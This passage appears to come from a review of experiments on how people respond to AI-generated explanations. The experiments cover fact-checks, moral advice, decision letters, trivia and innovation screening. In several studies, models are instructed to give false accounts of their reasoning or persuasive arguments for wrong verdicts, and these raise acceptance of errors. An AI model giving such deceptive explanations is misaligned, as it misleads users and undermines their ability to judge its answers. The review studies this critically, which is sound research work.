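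One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a poor explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion or discussed something irrelevant, such as cats when the statement was about humans. A third saw a plausible explanation instead of a poor one. The researchers produced the plausible explanations by having ChatGPT argue both that each statement was true and that it was false, then showed the argument that matched the verdict. The table gives averages over the ten statements, calculated from the published figures for each. A changed verdict means that someone moved from "true" or no opinion to "false", or the reverse.

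| Participants saw | Moved towards the AI | Changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35.2% |

The verdict alone produced most of the effect. Adding a poor explanation barely strengthened it, so the boost that Langer and colleagues saw from an empty reason did not appear here. The effect barely weakened either, even though an explanation about cats for a claim about people is a good reason to doubt the fact-checker. Participants did notice the flaws, and 42% of those who saw poor explanations complained about the quality of the advice. They seem to have given the verdict some weight despite considering the explanation faulty.

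Plausible explanations made the AI's verdict more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the verdict alone, they raised the share of people who changed their own verdict by about 11 percentage points in both cases. The share who shifted their view at all rose by 17 points for wrong advice but only 6 for right advice, perhaps because people who were already nearly sure of a true claim could not become much surer.

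Before seeing the AI's advice, participants were on average right about three of the five statements for which the advice was wrong. When the wrong verdicts came with plausible explanations, the average became wrong on all three. With poor explanations it became wrong on one, and with no explanations it stayed right on all three. Averaging many people's opinions often cancels out individual mistakes, but not when the same argument pushes everyone in the same direction.

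#### Trust and change of opinion

Sergeeva and colleagues compared participants' trust in the assistant, which they rated at the end, with how far each person had moved on each statement. After allowing for the direction of the advice, the correlation averaged about 0.30 with bare verdicts, 0.27 with poor explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones. Even at 0.30, stated trust accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how far people moved.

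Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on the system's reputation when its explanations are missing or bad, but judge a plausible explanation on its merits. Someone can distrust an assistant and still think it has made a good point. The drop in correlation from 0.30 to 0.16 fits this account but is weak evidence for it because each group had only about 100 people. The correlations would have been low anyway, because a single rating of the assistant can't capture reactions to ten different statements.

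The participants had little incentive to be accurate, and no group rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the changes in ratings may have come from participants reconsidering on their own. This affects the estimate of the verdict's own influence more than the comparison between explanations.

### Plausible explanations with no connection to the prediction

The fact-checker's arguments at least addressed the claim. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call "bogus" explanations, which seem plausible to the reader but have no basis in how the AI reached its prediction.

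Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision entries, heard 20 seconds of each song, and guessed whether it had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI and could change their guesses. The researchers had set the predictions to be right half the time and to contradict the participant on about half the songs. One group also saw explanations. The researchers produced these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

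In this two-step design, people changed their answer only 8% of the time on average when the AI disagreed with them, with or without an explanation. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with explanations.

Stated trust, however, was higher with explanations (median −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without (−0.55). Spillner and colleagues highlight this mismatch between what people said and what they did, but none of the differences was significant and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also been more accurate before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), which gave its members more reason to keep their guesses.

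Of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. One participant did notice that explanations which seemed plausible individually contradicted each other, which nobody could have seen from a single reply.

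The experiment had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would have responded to them differently. Switching was also so rare that no explanation could have reduced it much.

#### Switching and experience with AI

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step design again with a more persuasive system. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. The explanations were genuine and showed how much each fact about the student had counted, using highlighted data, a bar chart or a written description of the weights.

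When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched 42.9% of the time. The table splits these cases by whether the AI was right and whether the participant had experience with AI. The d' values are calculated from the switching rates.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all versions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 0.27 |
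| No AI experience, written explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
| AI experience, all versions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 0.39 |
| AI experience, written explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 |

Among people without AI experience, those who read written explanations followed the AI about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can therefore report what the model used and still persuade people regardless of whether the model is right. The split by experience is exploratory, though, and people with AI experience may differ from those without it in other ways, such as education. The researchers also tested the written explanations and bar charts in a later round, with a different underlying model, so comparisons between formats are partly comparisons between systems.

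People may not have read much of what persuaded them. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong option to show they were paying attention. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI happened to agree with everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on their final decision when it agreed with them. People may therefore miss bad reasons for a conclusion they already hold because they don't read them.

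### Fake explanations alone and side by side

People are better at noticing a poor explanation when a better one is next to it. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from GPT-3.5. The suggestions came with 11 styles of explanation or none. For the fake styles, the researchers instructed the model to give a deliberately false account of its reasoning. These accounts misled people about the model's reasons, which is different from using deceptive arguments to defend a false answer.

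People first rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Their trust in the assistant averaged close to 4, with no significant difference between styles (p = 0.60), so they trusted fake explanations about as much as ordinary ones. When they then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, the styles differed clearly, and fake explanations ranked below ordinary ones.

When participants could compare responses, they still preferred false accounts of the reasoning to a response that gave no account and only claimed effort. In that response, the assistant said it had thought deeply and considered many possibilities before choosing the headline. This claim is an empty reason much like the one given at the photocopier, and some participants said it made them trust the response less.

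Sharma and colleagues interpret the rankings as a sign that people value faithfulness. But they assume that the model explains itself accurately unless told to lie, so the ordinary explanations may have been unfaithful too. Readers can't see faithfulness in the text, so they were probably reacting to something else. When a model has to invent a false reason for a headline, that reason may well be stranger or less relevant. So the rankings show that people could tell the two kinds of text apart, perhaps only by how plausible they were.

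Ranking also forces people to choose, so it can turn a faint preference into a consistent order. The separate ratings are probably closer to how users react, although participants each saw a series of responses and so did not rate them in complete isolation.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Even when the information is relevant, the way a reason is phrased can make it seem more useful than it is. For example, an AI could give a causal explanation, that a driver was under the alcohol limit because he had eaten, or a counterfactual one, that he would have been over it if he hadn't. Warren and colleagues found in 2023 that people trusted an AI more and were more satisfied with it when it gave counterfactual explanations, but they predicted its decisions equally well with either kind.

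Four later experiments examined this gap. Participants studied 16 decisions by an app, each with an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanations were. They then faced 16 new cases without the app. Some participants saw the app judge whether drinkers were over the driving limit, while others saw it judge whether chemicals were safe to handle, using unfamiliar technical measures.

In the first experiment, 177 people tried to predict what the app would decide. They rated counterfactual explanations roughly 0.7 standard deviations more helpful, but those explanations did not make their predictions more accurate. Familiarity with the subject mattered more. Predictions were 66% accurate for alcohol and 56% accurate for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

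In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations agreed with the app's correct decisions slightly more often, but counterfactuals did better on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better on six. Counterfactuals helped when the outcome was good, while causal explanations helped when it was bad. In both situations, the better explanation mentioned the danger, such as being over the limit. The benefit may therefore have come more from the warning than from the counterfactual form.

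The last two experiments reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less, for example, put someone over the limit. People no longer found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. They also rated the explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, the reverse of the pattern with the correct app. Their own answers matched the faulty app's decisions 42% to 43% of the time for alcohol and 52% to 53% for chemicals. People who knew something about drinking could see that the reasons were backwards and relied on their own knowledge, but they had nothing to check the reasons about chemicals against.

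## Justifications of moral and administrative decisions

Many decisions that people ask AI to justify have no agreed right answer, unlike factual questions such as whether a platypus lays eggs. Suppose someone promises to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. A chatbot can argue for either sale. Without knowing which is right, researchers can't count a rater's verdict as a hit or a false acceptance, so they can't calculate d' or c. Instead, they usually ask people how good, plausible or fair the justification is, or measure how much it changes their opinions.

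An expert's opinion can't be used as the correct answer. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks.

Raters can spot some faults in a moral justification without an answer key. It may rest on a false or irrelevant premise, or contradict what the same adviser says elsewhere. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found the chatbot highly inconsistent as a moral adviser. Asked in different words whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes said yes and sometimes no. Anyone who saw both replies would notice the inconsistency, but a user normally sees only one. Even a justification without these faults doesn't show that its verdict is right, because in a real dilemma two justifications with true and relevant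 premises can support opposite verdicts.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

In a later experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether such advice is influential because of the reasons it gives. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Everyone first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, either for or against the sacrifice. Half of the texts kept ChatGPT's argument, and the other half gave only its recommendation. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows how many thought that pushing the stranger was right.

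| Named source | Advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from adding an argument. When the source was ChatGPT, the gap between people advised to push and people advised not to was 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without one. Across both sources, adding an argument narrowed the gap by an average of 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the data are also consistent with an argument widening the gap by about 3 points at most.

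People did, however, rate ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument than without one, at 3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers who had collected only these ratings would have concluded that the argument made the advice more persuasive.

The size of the recommendation's effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, and those people had probably given the advice less attention. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have thought without it.

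Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a moral dilemma welcome any advice because it relieves them of a painful choice, and that they find the advice plausible because they have followed it. But they didn't measure relief, and the published version, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might offer" an easy way out. The arguments may also have told people little they didn't know, since anyone who reads the dilemma can see that five lives are more than one and that pushing someone to their death is terrible.

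#### Good, absent and absurd reasons

Everyday dilemmas are a useful test of the relief account because few people agonise over decisions like selling a laptop. In one of three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett had 663 people judge an everyday dilemma, chat with an AI adviser, read its advice and then judge the dilemma again. The advice always favoured the selfish option, such as selling the laptop for $300 rather than $200. One version gave reasons that seemed sensible, another retold the dilemma at matching length without giving reasons, and a third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

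On a 100-point scale, advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Advice with sensible reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice without reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Advice without reasons influenced people even when little was at stake, so relief from a painful choice can't fully explain the effect.

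Their claim that sensible reasons were just as persuasive as no reasons is too strong. The published averages imply that people moved about 10 points when given sensible reasons and about 7 when given none. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so the reasons could have doubled the effect or done nothing. The sensible reasons also may not have been very good, since they came from a set of selfish arguments that people in an earlier study rated 39 out of 100 for quality on average.

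Absurd reasons provoked a backlash, whereas vague or irrelevant explanations barely weakened a fact-checker's verdict in Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment. A reason involving sentient laptops is a much clearer warning sign than a vague paragraph. Neither experiment tested the ordinary case in between, a justification that reads well but has one false premise.

The adviser's record seemed to matter less than its advice on the dilemma at hand. In another study by Landes and colleagues, with 490 people, some participants used an adviser that had earlier given them useless answers. When one person's teammates weren't doing their share, it told that person to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People trusted this adviser much less than a competent one, but its later, sensible-sounding advice did not influence them detectably less.

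### Moral explanations rated against people's

Other researchers have tested whether people rate an AI's moral explanations above those of human writers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or wasn't wrong. One passage in each pair was by GPT-4 and the other by a university student. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. They didn't tell participants at this stage that an AI was involved.

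People rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy and fair than the student's, and agreed with them more, but did not find them more compassionate. The preference was consistent across people but modest. For agreement, the typical participant chose GPT-4's passage two more times out of ten than the student's, for example six times to four.

In the published example, both writers condemn a robbery at gunpoint because it harms an innocent person. The student writes that it "affected the other man immensely", while GPT-4 refers to a violation of his "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's phrase is more precise, but much of the difference is vocabulary. GPT-4's passages were also about 25% longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style, and Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge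 that style and content are hard to separate.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4o against a higher standard, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. But raters who disagree with Appiah's verdict may mark him down however well he argues for it.

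In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove the difference in style between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model and used only dilemmas from after GPT-4's release, so that it couldn't have seen his answers. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found the two about equally useful, with GPT-4's scoring 0.11 points higher on a 7-point scale (margin of error 0.37). Participants who saw both replies side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

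This advantage is smaller than one might expect from the earlier results, perhaps partly because the styles were matched. But the studies also used different models, dilemmas and questions. The side-by-side preference was clearest among the public, at 59.6%. Ethicists and clergy chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so they may have had no preference or a strong one.

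### Reasons for public decisions

Authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to each judge three decisions. These concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual childcare place near her home, and a psychology student applying for a master's programme. Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on 7-point scales.

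The letters differed in the reasons they gave. In the childcare case, the plainest letter told the mother only that the authority couldn't offer her a place. A second added the empty reason that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. A third gave the general criteria. Two others added a detail about her own case. In one, the centres she had chosen were full, and in the other, she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

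The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average fairness rating, compared with giving none.

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General criteria | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +1.10 | +0.74 |
| Criteria and the cause of the result | +1.22 | +0.82 |

Individual reasons worked much better than general ones, particularly for automated decisions, which people otherwise considered less fair than human ones. This is stronger evidence that people paid attention to content than the ratings of moral advice are. If people had cared only about whether the letter contained a reason, the sentence about regulations would have worked as well as the others.

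Results varied by decision. When a human decided university admissions, the regulations sentence did about as well as the individual reasons and better than the general criteria. In the childcare case, telling the mother that the centres were full worked better than telling her that she could have looked further away. She had asked for a place within walking distance, so the second reason may have sounded like blame for a reasonable request.

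The experiment doesn't show whether people can tell a good individual reason from a bad one. Nobody read a letter with a false reason, and participants had no way to check whether the centres were full. The letters with individual reasons were also longer and more informative than the others. A follow-up could give people a list of vacancies with the letter, and make the stated reason true for some applicants and false for others. If false reasons raised perceived fairness as much as true ones, the benefit would come from how specific the letter seemed.

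### Reasons, prose, agreement and relief

Raters may score a justification highly because its reasons are good, because it is well written, because they already agreed with it or because they were relieved to get any answer. Comparing equally fluent justifications for opposite verdicts helps to separate these explanations. In the first of the studies by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the same instructions to write four sentences for the selfish option and four for the generous one in each of six dilemmas. Readers' judgements differed by about 13 points out of 100 depending on which side they had read, so the model's text could shift judgements in either direction.

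The 189 participants rated the generous advice at 78.9 out of 100 for quality and the selfish advice at 39.2. The same model wrote both at the same length, so style and length can't easily explain the gap. Most of it could reflect people's dislike of selfish verdicts, but the selfish arguments could also have been worse, since the one about the laptop assumes that the uncle will "likely understand". Asking readers for their own verdict first would help separate these explanations. If readers then gave higher ratings to the justification that supported their own verdict, agreement would be driving the ratings.

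Each of the other explanations needs its own comparison.

| Possible cause of high ratings | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Whether the facts of the case confirm the premises, with the same verdict and style | Ratings fall when a premise is false |
| Good prose | Plain or polished wording of the same reasons | Ratings rise with polish |
| Relief | Advice from ChatGPT or from a coin toss | People follow the coin about as often |

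Administrative decisions can make the first comparison easier, because a lender or an authority has rules that it can apply correctly or incorrectly. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes such an experiment. Participants read letters about five credit card applications and judged whether each algorithm-assisted decision was correct. In two cases the lender had decided correctly, accepting an applicant with a clean record and rejecting one with four recent debt collection accounts. The other three decisions contained errors because the algorithm had used wrong data, relied too heavily on one factor or ignored a relevant one.

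Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed the applicant's data next to the average for past applicants. Another listed the factors the algorithm used and the weight of each, a third combined the two, and the last added the decision rule. The main outcome was the share of the five decisions that people judged correctly. The researchers planned for 8,860 participants, enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between formats. They also asked how helpful people found the information and how confident they would be in disagreeing with the decision, so the study can identify explanations that people like but that don't help them find errors.

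More detail about the algorithm could even hide some errors. For the applicant with a clean record, the simplest explanation listed six facts, including income and existing credit limit, while the combined one listed only the two that the algorithm had used. A reader who sees only those two may find it harder to notice that the algorithm has ignored something important. An answer key of this kind can show whether people notice that a lender has misapplied its rules, but not whether the rules are fair.

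### The value of acceptance

Acceptance arguably matters in public decisions even when it is weak evidence of the quality of the reasons. Henning and Langenbach cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people are more willing to obey the law and cooperate with authorities when they consider the procedures fair. An accurate system that people regard as arbitrary may therefore work badly in practice. Henning and Langenbach add that using procedures the public considers fair has value apart from its effect on compliance.

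This is a good reason to measure perceived fairness, and ratings do so directly. The reason applies less well to moral advice from a chatbot, which nobody has to obey. Landes and colleagues argue that following such advice without weighing its reasons can weaken people's own moral understanding. If so, greater acceptance could be harmful.

The reply also does not show that an accepted decision is justified. In the German experiment, a sentence with no information about the case raised perceived fairness by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so an authority could gain some acceptance without making better decisions. Acceptance also affects whether anyone discovers a mistake. The credit letters invited applicants to challenge the decision if they could give a valid reason. Applicants whom the lender wrongly rejected are less likely to do so if the letter convinced them that the decision was fair.

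## Whether raters can tell sound reasons from unsound ones

With questions of fact, unlike most moral dilemmas, researchers can plant a fault in an explanation and count how many people notice it. The fault can lie in the answer, the facts or the logic. Suppose a chatbot says that the platypus doesn't lay eggs. Anyone who knows that platypuses lay eggs can reject the answer without reading further. If the chatbot adds that the platypus is a marsupial, a reader needs to know some zoology to catch the error. If it adds instead that the platypus has fur and that many furry animals live on land, both statements are true, but a reader can see from the text alone that they don't support the answer. One would therefore expect people to be better at spotting bad logic than factual errors.

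### Wrong answers

According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Si and colleagues got a similar result in a 2023 study of 80 crowdworkers who checked facts with help from a language model, though each condition had only 16 people.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people. They used 12 trivia questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't). For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Each participant saw eight questions with answers from a fictional AI, half of which were wrong. An answer could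 come with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| Participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d' values are calculated from the agreement rates. Two are negative because the researchers chose questions that mislead people, so the AI's wrong answers often matched what participants would have guessed.

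Averaged over answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 70.3% to 79.1%, and with wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%. People who saw an explanation agreed with the AI about four times in five, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations made no detectable difference to d', which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. These results confirm the earlier findings with a larger sample and a newer model.

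Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. When responses had no sources, the explanations for right answers averaged 5.52 and those for wrong answers averaged 5.51. ChatGPT's explanations were about as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones, at least to readers who didn't know the answer. Explanations also made participants less likely to ask for more information. Without sources, they wrote a follow-up question for about two-thirds of the answers without an explanation but for only 28% of those with one.

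Sources were more useful. They raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong and had given sources, people answered correctly only 37.0% of the time even if they clicked, and 24.2% if they didn't. As in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment, people chose whether to click, so clicking may not explain the whole gap.

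#### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't either.

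Kim's participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Some of them noticed the contradictions, since 19 wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with the AI when it contradicted itself. Si and colleagues had earlier found that contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers too.

Yet people still agreed with wrong answers about 70% of the time when the explanation undermined the answer, compared with 73.2% when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues report that people relied on wrong answers less with a contradictory explanation than with none, but the difference of 3.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The contradictions seem to have removed the extra agreement that an explanation brings, without making people more likely to reject the answer than if it had no explanation.

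ChatGPT happened to produce these contradictions. The researchers didn't vary them deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. For instance, someone with a rough idea of Brazil's size might have doubted that answer even without the contradiction.

### False facts and invalid logic

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) examined explanations that argue for the wrong verdict, which they call "deceptive" even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences such as "This is false because…" for both true and false news headlines.

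Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a verdict, and others saw a verdict with an explanation. A preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. The published results cover 589 people who judged headlines.

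A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and that an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more harmful, as in Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment with health claims.

Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. This comparison isn't quite fair. If someone already rates a true headline at 4.5 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only half a point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3.5. A fairer test would compare people whose initial ratings are equally far from the verdict they read.

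#### The test of logical validity

The researchers classified the explanations as logically valid or invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For false headlines, people gave ratings 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). This drop is about as large as the 0.32 points that explanations added overall, so an invalid explanation may have been no more persuasive than a verdict without an explanation.

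A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise. The marsupial argument, for example, is valid but relies on the false premise that the platypus is a marsupial, while the argument about animals with fur is invalid even though its premises are all true. People in this experiment were therefore more persuaded by valid arguments with a false premise than by invalid arguments. This fits the expectation that readers can judge logic from the text but can't check facts they don't know.

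However, the result for true headlines doesn't fit. Readers who noticed that an argument against a true headline was invalid should have kept more of their belief in the headline. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower when the argument was invalid, though the estimate is also consistent with no effect. Perhaps a muddled explanation made people doubt the headline whichever side it argued for.

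The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of ratings. The study used 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each. If these were split evenly, each combination of headline and logic had only about seven explanations, and one unusually silly explanation could have shifted the average for its group. The analysis treats the ratings as independent, even though each person gave many.

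### Fallacies and the stated author

People can be much better at spotting bad logic when asked to look for it. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 US adults a short introduction to logical fallacies and had them rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. The writer of one fallacious comment argued that people should stick with tradition because fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years.

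The researchers varied only what participants read about the author. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People rated comments without a fallacy 3.84 on average, and the stated author made little difference. They rated these comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones when no author was named, but only about half a point higher when they thought a human had written the comments.

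The human name more likely made people check less than made them more generous, since generosity should have helped the sound comments too. Participants who read that a human was the main author finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 minutes for everyone else, and were about as confident in their judgements. The effect is surprisingly large for a one-line label and needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

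People were not much stricter with comments labelled as AI-written than with unlabelled ones, so the human label accounts for most of the difference. Chatbot users know an AI wrote what they are reading, which puts them in one of the groups that did better. Someone reading the same reasoning in a colleague's email may not know an AI wrote it, and may check it less carefully.

The participants also had an easier task than most users because they had just learned what fallacies are, had to rate only logic, and read short comments. The study shows that ordinary readers can recognise bad reasoning under these conditions, but not that they would look for it when a chatbot answers a question they care about.

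### Cues that raters use

When people can't judge an argument directly, they may rely on its appearance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer to a question, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave a final answer, which could be its original answer, one of the AI answers or a new one.

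The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The features that predicted a right answer included how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The team's choices were easier to predict from quotations (70%), similarity of meaning (66%) and word overlap (63%).

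Gor and colleagues conclude that people trust surface features when they should look for real understanding. An AI system chosen at random was right 59.4% of the time, so someone who always predicted "right" would have scored about 59%. Predictions based on coherence did about 13 percentage points better. But the ratings for understanding and coherence came from a language model that may have known some of the answers, so they could reflect whether the answer was right as well as how good the reasoning was. A player who looked for coherence might not do nearly as well.

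Quotations may also be a useful cue, since an explanation that quotes a clue from the question may be using that clue to reach its answer. Whether the explanation drew on evidence in the question was among the best predictors of both outcomes. In one case, a team abandoned an answer that one AI system supported with 95% confidence and switched to the other system's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question more closely.

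The predictions also don't prove that the features caused the choices. When teams revised their answers, they said they followed agreement between the two AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and the explanation in only 4.4%. Quotations may have appeared with answers that the players already found convincing for other reasons.

#### How well the experts did

These players used the AI well overall. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. When they started with a correct answer, they gave it up for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. Over the tournament, they also got better at choosing between systems that disagreed, improving from 27.1% correct to 75.0%.

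That improvement may have had little to do with reading explanations. Teams could see which systems did well from round to round, and one player described the choice as "trust System 1, not System 7, bro".

An AI system's agreement could also mislead teams. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

### Explanations that persuade people to reject

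An AI's good-sounding reason for rejecting something can be just as persuasive as one for accepting a wrong answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers.

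One group judged entries without AI help, another saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Explanations made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

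*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer account of the study, reports that recommendations without explanations improved decisions and that adding explanations removed the benefit. People who read the explanations rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should have gone through. In the 2025 abstract, however, both groups with AI help did better than people working alone. In both accounts the explanations did not help, but whether they removed the benefit may depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

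The size of the effect is also uncertain. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post, reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% among people working alone. If those figures are right, the explanations hardly changed how often people followed the AI overall, and must mainly have changed which recommendations they followed, with more agreement on rejections and less on passes.

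The experts' verdicts are also judgments that could be wrong, unlike a fact such as Brazil's population, because promising inventions are hard to recognise even for experts. A "wrongful rejection" here means that a screener rejected an invention against the panel's verdict. But the panel's verdicts didn't depend on which explanation a screener read, so a rise in these rejections is still a reason for concern.

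Someone who rejects an entry because the AI said to has accepted the AI's advice. If researchers measured persuasion only by how many entries people passed, the explanations would seem to have made people more critical, even though they had made them more deferential to the AI.

A bad explanation can also lead people to reject an AI's answer when the answer is correct. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but the extra overrides were no more accurate.

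### When raters notice faults

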